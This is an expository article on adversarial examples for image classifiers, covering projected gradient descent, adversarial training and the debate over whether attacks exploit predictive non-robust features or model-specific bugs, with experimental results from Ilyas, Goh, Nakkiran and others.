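# Non-robust features and perceptually aligned gradients: what adversarial examples show about what image classifiers learn

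## Background: attacks on inputs, robust training and the question in dispute

An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. The best-known cases are photographs. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported that accurate image classifiers fail on pictures that a person can't tell apart from ones they classify correctly. A year later, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made GoogLeNet, a Google image classifier, label a panda as a gibbon without changing any pixel value by more than the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

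Yet these same networks do well on photographs outside their training data, so they have learned something that works. Researchers disagree about what that is, and about whether the tiny changes act on it or on some unrelated weakness.

### A classifier and its two gradients

An image classifier is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It computes a score for each class from an image's pixel values, and its answer is the class with the highest score. A loss function measures the quality of the classifier's output as a single number, which is low when the correct label gets a high probability and high when it does not. It is usually written $L(\theta, x, y)$, for weights $\theta$, image $x$ and correct label $y$.

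Standard training looks for weights that give a low average loss on the training images. It uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, a list of how much a small change in each weight would change the loss. The training program shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, without changing the images, and then repeats the process with a new batch.

An attack changes the image instead of the weights. The attacker holds the weights fixed and differentiates the same loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the input gradient, $\nabla_x L$. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes the weight gradients in training, also computes this gradient with little compute. The input gradient has one entry for each pixel value, so it can be displayed as a picture. This picture looks like noise for ordinary networks, but it shows some recognizable structure for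 networks trained to resist attack, and researchers call such gradients perceptually aligned.

### How much an attacker may change

A perturbation budget, written $\varepsilon$, limits how much an attacker can change an image. Under the L-infinity norm, no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. Under the L2 norm, the Euclidean length of the whole change (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes) may not exceed $\varepsilon$, so an attacker can make larger changes to a few pixels or smaller changes to many.

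Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and frog. Some use Restricted ImageNet, which groups part of the much larger ImageNet photograph collection into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and insect, because adversarial training on all of ImageNet was hard and took a lot of computation.

A perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ can only be interpreted together with its norm. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in all. On a scale from 0 to 1, a common L-infinity budget is 8/255, or about 0.03. Changing every value by that much produces a change with an L2 length of about 1.7. A common L2 budget is 0.5, or slightly more than 2/255 per value if spread evenly. Both norms are also crude measures of whether a person would notice a change, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017),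 in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, left better measures of visual similarity to future research.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It works on one image at a time:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current image.
3. Take a small step that raises the loss. Under an L-infinity budget, every pixel value goes up or down by the same amount $\alpha$, according to the sign of its gradient entry. Under an L2 budget, the step follows the gradient itself, rescaled to a fixed length.
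4. If the new image lies outside the budget, move it back to the nearest point inside. This is the projection.
5. Return to step 2, for a set number of rounds.

For the L-infinity case the update is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right),$$

where $\Pi$ stands for the projection. The name says "descent" although the loss goes up, since raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative. In the targeted version, which matters a great deal later, the attacker picks a wrong class and lowers the loss for that class instead.

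In a toy example, a linear classifier gives a three-pixel "image" $x = (0.6, 0.4, 0.5)$ the score $s = 2x_1 - 3x_2 + x_3$, where a positive score means "cat" and a negative one "dog". The score is $s = 1.2 - 1.2 + 0.5 = 0.5$, so the classifier correctly answers "cat". The logistic loss for that label is $\ln(1 + e^{-s})$, about 0.47. Its gradient with respect to the pixels is about $(-0.76, 1.13, -0.38)$, which is the weights times a negative number.

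Let the L-infinity budget be 0.1 and the step size 0.06. The signs of the gradient are minus, plus, minus, so one step gives $(0.54, 0.46, 0.44)$. The score falls to 0.14, and the answer is still "cat". A second step gives $(0.48, 0.52, 0.38)$, where each pixel is 0.12 away from its original value. This exceeds the budget, so the projection moves the point back to $(0.5, 0.5, 0.4)$. The score is now $-0.1$, the loss is 0.74, and the answer is "dog".

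No other change within the budget would have lowered this classifier's score more. The drop of 0.6 is the budget times the sum of the absolute weights, and that sum grows with the number of pixels. With 3,072 inputs, weights of size 0.01 and a budget of 8/255, an attacker can shift the score by nearly 1. Random noise of the same size per pixel would typically shift it by about 0.02, because the positive and negative changes mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues saw the effect in a logistic regression that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. A single gradient-sign step with a budget of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%, although the digits were still readable.

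Deep networks are nonlinear, so the gradient changes as the image changes. PGD therefore takes many small steps rather than one big one.

### Adversarial training

One way to defend a model against an attack is to train it on the images the attack produces. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on an equal mix of clean images and images altered by a one-step attack, and its error rate on such attacks fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on images with random noise of the same size barely helped, leaving the error rate at 86.2%.

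Mądry and colleagues, a group at MIT, gave the idea the form that most later work uses:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\right].$$

For fixed weights, the inner maximum is reached by the perturbation $\delta$, within the set $S$ that the budget allows, that raises the loss on a given image the most. The outer minimum is over the weights, and it is reached by those that make this worst-case loss lowest on average over the data. In practice, the training program runs PGD on each batch of images, keeps the original labels, and updates the weights with the gradient computed at the perturbed images.

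Training against PGD could fail in two ways. First, the weight update might not lower the worst-case loss. Danskin's theorem, an old result in optimisation, guarantees that it does for smooth functions and exact maxima, but common networks are not smooth and PGD finds only approximate maxima. The evidence that the updates work is therefore that the loss under attack fell during training. Second, PGD might miss the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times from random points around the same image, and the runs ended in many different places with almost the same loss. This is good evidence, but not proof, of their conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone does much better.

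Robustness also depends on the strength of the attack used in training. Networks trained against one-step attacks with a large perturbation budget learned to withstand those attacks but showed no resistance to projected gradient descent (PGD), a multi-step attack.

### Robust accuracy and transfer

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack at a stated budget. Any measured value is an upper limit, since a better attack can only lower it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, give figures for CIFAR-10 with L2 budgets that show how wide the gap is:

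| Training | Unmodified images | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

The adversarially trained network loses between four and five percentage points of accuracy on ordinary images. Under the harsher L-infinity budget of 8/255, Mądry and colleagues had reached 87.3% on ordinary images and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. These results date from 2017 and 2019, so they give a sense of scale but don't show what is possible now. A model that keeps much of its accuracy under attack is called robust.

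Adversarial examples made for one model often fool another, which is called transfer. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, ran targeted PGD against one CIFAR-10 network and tested the resulting images on a new network of the same design, trained from a different random start. The new network gave the attacker's chosen wrong class 52.1% of the time for an L-infinity budget of 8/255, and 82.5% of the time for a large L2 budget of 2.5. There are nine wrong classes, so general confusion would not produce agreement at these rates. Something the two networks share must be responsible, but transfer alone does not show whether it is the data, the architecture or the training method.

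### Explanations before 2019

Most early explanations treated adversarial examples as an aberration. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that they sit in pockets so rare that a test set never hits one, yet so densely scattered that one lies near every image, as rational numbers lie near every real number. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that nothing explains why training should produce such pockets. They blamed overfitting, because the boundary between classes extends beyond the thin region where natural images lie and can tilt until it runs close alongside that region. Goodfellow and colleagues blamed local linearity, which lets many small changes add up, as in the toy example. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reported measurements that count against this account. It found that an image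 and its one-step adversarial version lie in different linear regions of a network, with more bends along the attack direction than along a random one. A function can bend often and still run roughly straight, however, so a looser version of the linear account may survive. Other theorists pointed to high dimension itself, since for some data distributions any boundary passes close to a large share of the inputs and no classifier can be robust. Ilyas and colleagues replied that this cannot fully explain adversarial examples for real photographs, because adversarial training produces reasonably robust classifiers on them.

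### Two worlds

Ilyas and colleagues, also at MIT, thought these explanations had missed a possibility. Standard training rewards a model for using any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns people can't see, and the attacks might act on those patterns. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), their reply to critics in the online journal Distill, framed the question as a choice between two worlds.

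In World 1, the model is sensitive to directions that do not help it on new data. Suppose training accidentally put a large weight on a quantity that carries no information about the class of natural images. An attacker can then flip the model's answer by changing that quantity slightly, even though the model's correct answers never depended on it.

In World 2, the attack reverses a non-robust feature that the classifier's correct answers depend on. A non-robust feature is a pattern that predicts the label on new images but that a small perturbation can reverse. Nakkiran gives a visible analogy. Aeroplanes usually appear against blue sky, so blue is evidence for a plane, and an attack that turns a dog into a "plane" may well make the picture bluer. The claim about World 2 is that classifiers also use patterns of this kind that people cannot see.

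In World 1, models would lose the vulnerability as they improved, for example by overfitting less. In World 2, even a model that generalises very well will stay fragile unless its training prevents it from using non-robust features.

An experiment can distinguish the two worlds. Researchers make adversarial examples for one model, label each with the wrong class that the attack targeted, train a new model on only these examples, and test it on ordinary photographs. If World 1 is correct, the new model should fail, because the only link between its training images and their labels is useless for classifying natural images. The new model should do better than chance in World 2, where the perturbations carry real information about the target class.

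Engstrom and colleagues accept, and Nakkiran insists, that the two worlds can coexist. One attack might exploit a useful feature and another an accidental flaw in the classifier. Much of the later argument is about which of these the usual attacks exploit, and why.

That argument has produced four accounts. Ilyas and colleagues hold that attacks exploit predictive features in the data, which a model trained only for accuracy will learn. Nakkiran holds that there are also many adversarial bugs, which are examples that exploit a quirk of one trained model rather than a pattern in the data. A third view is that non-robust features are shortcuts favoured by a particular training method, and that a different method might not learn them. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) argues that networks are vulnerable because they pack more features into a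 layer than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and an attack on one disturbs the others.

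## The view that attacks exploit predictive features in the data

Ilyas and colleagues claim that attacks act on predictive patterns that people can't see. The claim is hard to refute when stated this loosely, because almost any attack changes some pattern. They therefore defined its terms, then built training sets on which it predicts different results than rival explanations do.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

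The definitions assume two classes, labeled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, such as the value of one pixel or a measure of how furry the picture looks. Every feature is rescaled to mean zero and variance one over the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, so multiplying a feature by ten doesn't make it count for more.

A feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if

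$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] \ge \rho.$$

When the two classes are equally common, the left side is the correlation between the feature and the label, which lies between $-1$ and $1$. A feature with a negative correlation is just as informative, since $-f$ is then useful.

A feature is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma > 0$, if it keeps a correlation of at least $\gamma$ under attack:

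$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma.$$

The average is again over $\mathcal{D}$, and $\Delta(x)$ is the set of changes the budget allows for image $x$. The infimum means that, for each image, the attacker chooses the allowed change that pushes the feature furthest towards the wrong class.

A useful, non-robust feature is $\rho$-useful for some $\rho$ clearly above zero, but it is not $\gamma$-robustly useful for any $\gamma \ge 0$. Its average correlation with the true label is negative under attack, so an attacker can turn evidence for the right class into evidence for the wrong one.

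Whether a feature counts as robust depends on the perturbation budget and the norm used to measure it, as Ilyas and colleagues emphasize. The same feature may be robust at an L2 budget of 0.1 and non-robust at 0.5. People choose the norm because it roughly matches what they can see, but a pattern in the data can be predictive without being robust under that norm.

The last ingredient is a classifier, which adds up its features with weights and reports the sign:

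$$C(x) = \mathrm{sgn}\left(b + \sum_{f\in F} w_f \, f(x)\right).$$

In a deep network, $F$ is the set of values in the layer just before the output. The simplest loss is minus the average of $y$ times the sum in brackets. Raising the weight $w_f$ lowers this loss at a rate of $\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)]$, the usefulness of the feature, whether or not the feature is robust. Adversarial training computes the loss after the attack, so putting weight on a non-robust feature tends to raise the loss.

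### A distribution where accuracy requires fragility

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) had already used an artificial distribution to illustrate the idea. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One strong feature, $x_1$, equals $y$ 95% of the time and $-y$ otherwise. Another $d$ features are weak, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 3/\sqrt{d} = 0.03$, each weak feature is so noisy that its sign matches the label only 51.2% of the time.

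The average of all 10,000 weak features also has mean $0.03y$, but its standard deviation is only $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$. Its sign is wrong only when the noise exceeds three standard deviations in the wrong direction, so it is correct about 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature. A classifier trained for accuracy will therefore rely on the average.

Now let an attacker shift every feature by up to 0.06. For a weak feature this is a small fraction of the ordinary noise, but it moves the mean from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$. The average then has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. The strong feature only moves from 1 to 0.94 and is as reliable as before. In the terms of the definitions:

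| Feature | Correlation with the label | Under attack with budget 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong feature $x_1$ | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| One weak feature | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Average of 10,000 weak features, rescaled | 0.95 | −0.95 |

Tsipras and colleagues prove a limit that holds for any classifier, however sophisticated. If the strong feature matches the label with probability $p$, a classifier with an error rate of at most $\delta$ on clean data has a robust accuracy of at most $\frac{p}{1-p}\delta$ against a budget of $2\eta$ or more. For $p = 0.95$ the bound is $19\delta$, so a classifier with 99% accuracy on clean data can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% accuracy at most 76%.

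The reason is that some attacked examples look exactly like clean examples of the other class. If an attack shifts the weak features of a positive example whose strong feature is right, the result has $x_1 = +1$ and weak features with mean $-0.03$. The 5% of clean negatives whose strong feature is wrong have the same distribution. A classifier with a 1% error rate can answer "positive" for at most a fifth of those negatives, so it is right on at most a fifth of the attacked positives whose strong feature is right. Since these make up 95% of attacked positives, the ones it gets right are at most 19% of the total.

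More data would not help, because even the best possible classifier for this distribution is fragile. Tsipras and colleagues show that adversarial training does help. With slightly stronger weak features, it gives a standard type of linear classifier 95% accuracy both with and without an attack. They found a similar pattern in linear classifiers for handwritten digits, where standard training put weight even on weakly correlated inputs and robust training did not. Standard training on the well-correlated inputs alone produced a robust classifier, and adding weaker inputs raised its accuracy but lowered its robustness.

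The view does not require accuracy and robustness to conflict. Ilyas and colleagues give another artificial example in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but standard training still produces a fragile one because it also uses a second, unnecessary predictive feature.

### Rebuilding the photographs without the non-robust features

A toy distribution proves only that the mechanism is possible. To test it on photographs, one would like to delete the non-robust features and see whether standard training then gives a robust classifier, as it did with the digits. But nobody has a list of the features in a photograph. Ilyas and colleagues used a robust model as a filter instead, and built a robust dataset, $D_R$, as follows:

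1. Train a classifier adversarially. For CIFAR-10 they used a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer design, with an L2 budget of 0.5. Write $g(x)$ for the values in its last hidden layer.
2. Take a training image $x$ with label $y$, and choose another training image $x_0$ at random, whatever its class.
3. Starting from $x_0$, adjust the pixels by gradient descent for 1,000 steps, so that the rebuilt image $x_r$ makes $\|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2$ as small as possible.
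4. Add $x_r$ to the new training set with the label $y$.

The rebuilt image produces nearly the same values in the robust model's last layer as $x$ does. Features that the robust model ignores should stay roughly as they were in $x_0$. Since $x_0$ is unrelated to the label, those features should be useless for learning.

They then trained a new network on the rebuilt images in the standard way and tested it on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a standard model as the filter.

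| Training images | Training method | Unmodified test images | L2 budget 0.25 | L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Standard | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| $D_R$ (robust filter) | Standard | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Control (standard filter) | Standard | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Standard training on $D_R$ raised robust accuracy at the smaller budget from 4.49% to 48.20%, although the training included no adversarial examples. In the control, the same rebuilding procedure with a standard filter gave no robustness, so the procedure itself was not the cause. To check that a weak attack had not inflated the result, Ilyas and colleagues also tried PGD with up to 2,500 steps and a second attack with a different loss. Neither lowered the accuracy by more than two points. Starting from random noise instead of a random photograph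 gave almost the same accuracy at the smaller budget (48.27%) and a higher one at the larger (29.40%). New networks with a different architecture from the filter also became robust, so the images did not simply encode the filter's weights.

The experiment counts against explanations that attribute networks' fragility entirely to the training procedure. Engstrom and colleagues call $D_R$ a counterexample to any claim that a standard training method, such as batch normalisation or stochastic gradient descent, makes networks fragile whatever the dataset. The network trained on $D_R$ used all these standard methods and was still fairly robust.

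But 48.20% is far below the filter's 82.48%. Part of the loss comes from imperfect generalisation. The network started from noise reached 77.33% robust accuracy on its own rebuilt training images, 62.49% on rebuilt versions of the test images, and 48.27% on the ordinary test images. A larger weakness in the evidence is that $D_R$ shows the effect of removing something from the images, but not that the removed part predicted the label. The filter might have removed directions that were merely easy to exploit.

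The images in the control dataset look more like the random starting picture than the picture whose label they were given, so a person would call most of the labels wrong. A network trained on these images still classified 87.68% of ordinary photographs correctly.

### Training on attacks alone

The next experiment tests the hint directly. It distinguishes World 1, where attacks exploit directions useless for classification, from World 2, where they reverse patterns that correct answers depend on.

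Ilyas and colleagues trained a standard classifier on the original images. They then ran targeted PGD on every training image, with 100 steps and an L2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 (3 for the larger images of Restricted ImageNet), and labeled each result with its target class. For $D_{\text{rand}}$, they picked each target at random, so an image's visible content carried no information about its new label. For $D_{\text{det}}$, the target was always the next class in a fixed order that wrapped from last to first. For example, if ship followed horse, every horse was labeled "ship".

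The perturbed pictures are nearly indistinguishable from the originals, so to a person both training sets look mislabelled. Ilyas and colleagues trained new networks on each of them in the standard way, and tested those networks on unmodified photographs with their correct labels:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| $D_{\text{rand}}$ | 63.3% | 87.9% |
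| $D_{\text{det}}$ | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10, and in World 1 the new networks should have done no better than that.

The toy distribution shows why $D_{\text{det}}$ is the stricter test. When a positive example is attacked towards the negative class and labelled negative, its weak features have a mean of $-0.03$, which agrees with the new label, but $x_1$ still equals $+1$ in 95% of cases. A learner can therefore predict the new labels with 99.9% accuracy by averaging the weak features, or with 95% accuracy by predicting the opposite sign to $x_1$. On clean data the first rule is still almost always right, but the second is wrong 95% of the time. The strong feature $x_1$ stands for the visible content of the pictures, so a network that learned mainly from that content in $D_{\text{det}}$ should score below chance on clean data.

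Ilyas and colleagues also graded the networks' answers against shifted labels, so that "ship" counted as correct for a horse, to measure how much the networks used each kind of information. The network trained on $D_{\text{det}}$ gave the true class for 43.7% of CIFAR-10 test images and the shifted class for 16.2%. The perturbations therefore had more influence than the visible content, though the visible content had some. About 40% of the answers matched neither class. The 43.7% does not measure how much of a normal classifier's accuracy comes from non-robust features, because the two kinds of information favored different answers in this test, whereas they normally agree.

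Another control used a robust model to generate the attacks. Small perturbations seldom change such a model's predictions, so they should carry little information about the target class. Networks trained on the resulting datasets reached 25.2% accuracy in the random version and 5.8% in the fixed version. When scored against the shifted labels, the network from the fixed version reached 65.5%, so it had, as expected, learned to match the visible content to the wrong labels. Training on relabelled PGD images therefore yields an accurate classifier only if the attacked model is one that attacks can fool.

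The researchers also checked that they had not tuned their networks to the CIFAR-10 test set, which many groups have reused for years. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set that Recht and colleagues collected, the networks trained on $D_{\text{rand}}$ and $D_{\text{det}}$ scored 55% and 44%. These scores are higher than the usual relation between results on the two test sets predicts.

The Restricted ImageNet figures are harder to interpret than the CIFAR-10 ones because the classes are very unequal in size. Of the 203 ImageNet classes in the collection, 118 are breeds of dog. If the test set keeps those proportions, a program that always answered "dog" would get about 58%, not far below the 64.4% from $D_{\text{det}}$. But a program wouldn't learn to do this from either relabelled dataset, since only about a tenth of the labels in each would be "dog", so the result is probably sound.

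Two researchers who doubted the finding, Gabriel Goh of OpenAI and Preetum Nakkiran, then at OpenAI and Harvard, each reproduced it with their own code, according to *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019). Goh reproduced both datasets with L2 attacks, and Nakkiran reproduced $D_{\text{det}}$ with L2 and L-infinity attacks. Nakkiran found it easy to make the experiment work, and the effect held under many changes of settings.

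The result is a serious problem for the idea that adversarial examples come from overfitting, since a quirk of one training sample should not help a new network classify new photographs. It also goes beyond a 2018 theory by Schmidt and colleagues, in which classifiers are fragile because robust learning needs more data than accurate learning. Ilyas and colleagues agree that robust learning needs more data, which follows from their own view because a robust learner has to ignore part of the information in each image. But in $D_{\text{rand}}$ and $D_{\text{det}}$, adversarial examples can stand in for training examples of the target class, which is impossible in Schmidt's model unless the attacker is so strong that no robust classifier exists.

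### Do robust features leak into the perturbations?

A network could also learn from mislabelled pictures because the attack might push ordinary, visible features slightly towards the target class, too little for a person to notice but enough for a learner to pick up. Engstrom and colleagues give a simple case. Suppose a feature equals 1 for cats and $-1$ for dogs, and an attacker can change it by 0.1. This feature is clearly robust. The attacker then assigns labels at random and perturbs each image towards its new label. Among images labelled "cat", half have the value 1.1 and half have $-0.9$, which gives an average of 0.1. Among images labelled "dog", the average is $-0.1$, so the feature is now slightly correlated with the labels. A learner that puts even a small positive weight on it will classify every clean cat and dog correctly without using any non-robust features.

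In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured how well a model could learn from the relabelled datasets using only robust features. He trained a robust linear classifier on CIFAR-10 and took its ten linear features, one per class. The effect of the worst attack on a linear feature has an exact formula, so he could certify the features' robustness at an L2 budget of 0.25 without running an attack. He then trained a new linear model on each relabelled dataset, with only these features as input. Its accuracy on the ordinary test set was 23.5% after training on $D_{\text{rand}}$ and 6.81% after training on $D_{\text{det}}$.

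Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, which makes the leak look small, but that total appears to be a mistake. His experiment used CIFAR-10, for which Ilyas and colleagues report 63.3%; their result for Restricted ImageNet is 87.9%. His total for $D_{\text{det}}$, 44%, does match the CIFAR-10 figure. Measured against 63.3%, the leaked features alone are enough for more than a third of the accuracy, or about a quarter after subtracting from both figures the 10% that guessing would give.

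Even that is a lower bound on the possible leak, as Goh points out, because robust features from a deep network would probably pick up more than the ten linear ones do. The control with a robust attack source also suggests a leak, since its perturbations should contain few non-robust features, yet the random version still gave 25.2% accuracy. But the deep network may not have used the leak, even if the leak could produce this accuracy, because it also had stronger signals available.

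For $D_{\text{det}}$, the same reasoning supports Ilyas and colleagues. In the cat-and-dog example, every cat is now labelled "dog", and the attack only lowers the cat feature from 1 to 0.9. The feature is still strongly correlated with the wrong label, so any learner that uses it will fail on clean images. Goh's score of 6.81% is below chance, as this predicts. He certified his features for a perturbation budget of 0.25, while the attack used 0.5, so some of them might not be robust to the full attack. But if the attack had reversed them, the score should have been above chance.

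Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the $D_{\text{det}}$ result. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the concern was valid and was one of their reasons for building $D_{\text{det}}$. The 43.7% is therefore better evidence than the more striking 63.3%.

### A flaw in the definition

Goh's other comment concerns the definitions. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, looked for such features among linear functions of the pixels, where the calculation is simple. For a linear feature with coefficients $a$, robust usefulness splits into two terms:

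$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y f(x+\delta)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[y f(x)\right] - \varepsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma}.$$

The first term is the ordinary correlation with the label, and the second is the damage an attacker can do. Its numerator $\|a\|_*$ is the furthest a change of unit length can move the raw feature (for an L2 budget, this is the Euclidean length of $a$), and its denominator $\|a\|_\Sigma$ measures how much the raw feature varies across natural images. A feature is fragile if natural images hardly vary along it, because a small change is then large by comparison.

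Goh computed the usefulness and robustness of the principal directions of variation in CIFAR-10 images for the task of telling trucks from frogs. High-frequency directions were less robust but also less useful, and no single direction was both clearly useful and clearly non-robust. However, he found two ways to combine directions into features that were both.

One way to build a predictive feature is to add up many fragile directions, each with the sign that matches the label. This is the weak-feature average of Tsipras and colleagues applied to real photographs, and it is what Ilyas and colleagues have in mind.

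The other way to get a useful, non-robust feature is to mix a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. Suppose $r$ has a correlation of 0.8 with the label and an attacker can barely move it. Suppose $n$ is independent of both $r$ and the label, but an attacker can move it by 5. The feature $(r+n)/\sqrt{2}$ has a correlation of $0.8/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.57, with the label, so it is useful. An attack that moves $n$ by the full 5 against the label brings the average product of feature and label down to $(0.8-5)/\sqrt{2}$, or about $-3$, so the feature is also non-robust. But all its information about the label comes from $r$, and the attack exploits only $n$. Goh calls such features contaminated.

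Under the formal definition, a classifier could therefore have useful, non-robust features and still belong entirely to World 1. It would have learned a sound feature combined with a useless one, and a better training method could remove the useless part without reducing accuracy.

Ilyas and colleagues agree that their definition allows this, but they argue that the experiment rules it out as a full explanation. If every feature that the attacks exploited were of this kind, the perturbations in $D_{\text{det}}$ would change only $n$. A new network would learn to associate $n$ with the label, which would not help it classify clean images, and $r$ with the wrong class, which would cause errors. It would therefore fail the ordinary test. Goh had made the same observation, and he describes finding a definition that separates the two cases as an open problem.

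The reply counts against contamination as the whole explanation, but it doesn't rule out a mixture. A network that gets 43.7% accuracy on clean images must have learned some predictive patterns from the perturbations, but part of each perturbation could still act on useless directions. The claim that non-robust features exist in the sense that matters therefore depends on the experiment with $D_{\text{det}}$, because the formal definition alone can't establish it.

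### Why perturbations carry information about classes

A linear classifier gives some idea of how a new model can learn from perturbations. Gradient descent from zero weights builds the weight vector by adding multiples of the positive training images and subtracting multiples of the negative ones. The classifier's input gradient points along its weights, so an attack towards the positive class adds a faint blend of the positive training images, minus a blend of the negative ones. If the labels are random, this blend is the only part of the attacked images that is consistently correlated with them, and a new linear classifier trained on these images will recover roughly the old weights.

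Theorists have extended this kind of result to simple networks. An early analysis, *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, covers networks with one hidden layer whose training images are all at right angles to each other, a condition that real photographs do not meet. In that setting, even perturbations of a few pixels contain enough class information to learn from. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024) dropped the condition on the data in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*. They prove that a very wide two-layer network trained on mislabelled adversarial examples gives the same predictions as one trained on correctly labelled clean images.

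These theorems help explain the experiments, but they are weaker support for the claim that photographs contain predictive patterns invisible to people. They hold for any data distribution, so they provide little evidence about what is in photographs.

The survey *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) describes a different kind of evidence. Researchers collected the smallest perturbations that fooled a network on many images and found the main directions in which those perturbations lie. When they projected the data onto these directions, discarding everything else in the images, accuracy barely changed. If attacks worked along directions unrelated to the classifier's correct answers, the projection should have greatly reduced accuracy. The strength of this evidence depends on how many directions were kept, because a projection onto enough of them removes very little.

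The effect of adversarial training on accuracy also fits this view. Tsipras and colleagues found that with few training images, adversarial training can improve accuracy on clean data, most clearly for handwritten digits. As the training set grows, this benefit shrinks, and eventually adversarial training lowers accuracy. This would be expected if standard training needs a lot of data to find many weak patterns and adversarial training prevents the network from using them. The evidence is indirect, because adversarial training is also a harder optimisation problem and might reduce accuracy for that reason alone.

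### Why attacks transfer

If attacks exploit patterns in the data, an adversarial example made for one network can fool another because both rely on some of the same patterns. In the toy distribution, every accurate classifier relies on the weak features in the same direction, whichever sample it was trained on, so a single shift against the label fools them all. Ilyas and colleagues argue that networks trained independently on photographs similarly learn overlapping sets of non-robust features, and that an attack that reverses the shared features can fool them too.

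If this is right, architectures that are better at learning the non-robust features a ResNet-50 uses should get higher test accuracy when trained on a $D_{\text{det}}$ made with a ResNet-50. Ordinary networks with those architectures should also be easier to fool with attacks made on a ResNet-50. Ilyas and colleagues tested five architectures and found that test accuracy and the attacks' success rate rose together. The pattern also held when they counted an attack as successful only if the network gave the attacker's chosen class.

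The correlation supports the shared-features explanation, but it rests on only five data points and doesn't separate the effect of the data from that of network design. An architecture that resembles a ResNet-50 might do well on both measures because the two networks process images alike, whatever the images contain.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) reports that adversarial examples made on a robust network fooled standard networks of other designs more often than examples made on a standard network did, although this advantage shrank as $\varepsilon$ increased further. If shared non-robust features were the only reason attacks transfer, examples made on standard networks should transfer best, because those networks use such features most. The paper attributes the result to robust features being more universal than non-robust ones. Some of what transfers may therefore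 be a change to features that robust and standard networks share.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found that attacks transfer poorly between networks trained for different objectives, which suggests that the sharing of features depends on the training method as well as the data. Some attacks hardly transfer at all. Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fool one network but not others, and a new network trained on them can't learn to classify ordinary photographs. Engstrom and colleagues added his dataset to their plot of the five architectures, and it falls on the same trend line, with no transfer and nothing learned. That supports their account of why attacks transfer, but it also means that an attack can fool a network without changing a predictive feature.

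## The view that attacks exploit defects of one trained model

Nakkiran designed an attack to avoid changing any features that other networks have learned to use. In his account, the input gradient that an attacker follows has two components. One moves the image towards real pictures of the target class, and the other is specific to the network under attack and unrelated to natural images. PGD follows both, but his attack is meant to follow only the second.

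### An attack that fools only one network

He trained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of the ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10 as the target $f$, and ten more from different random starts as an ensemble $f_1, \dots, f_{10}$. For an image $x$ with true label $y$ and a wrong target class $t$, the attack takes PGD-style steps to lower

$$L(f, x, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y).$$

The first term is low when the target network gives the wrong class, and the second is low when the other ten networks still give the right one.

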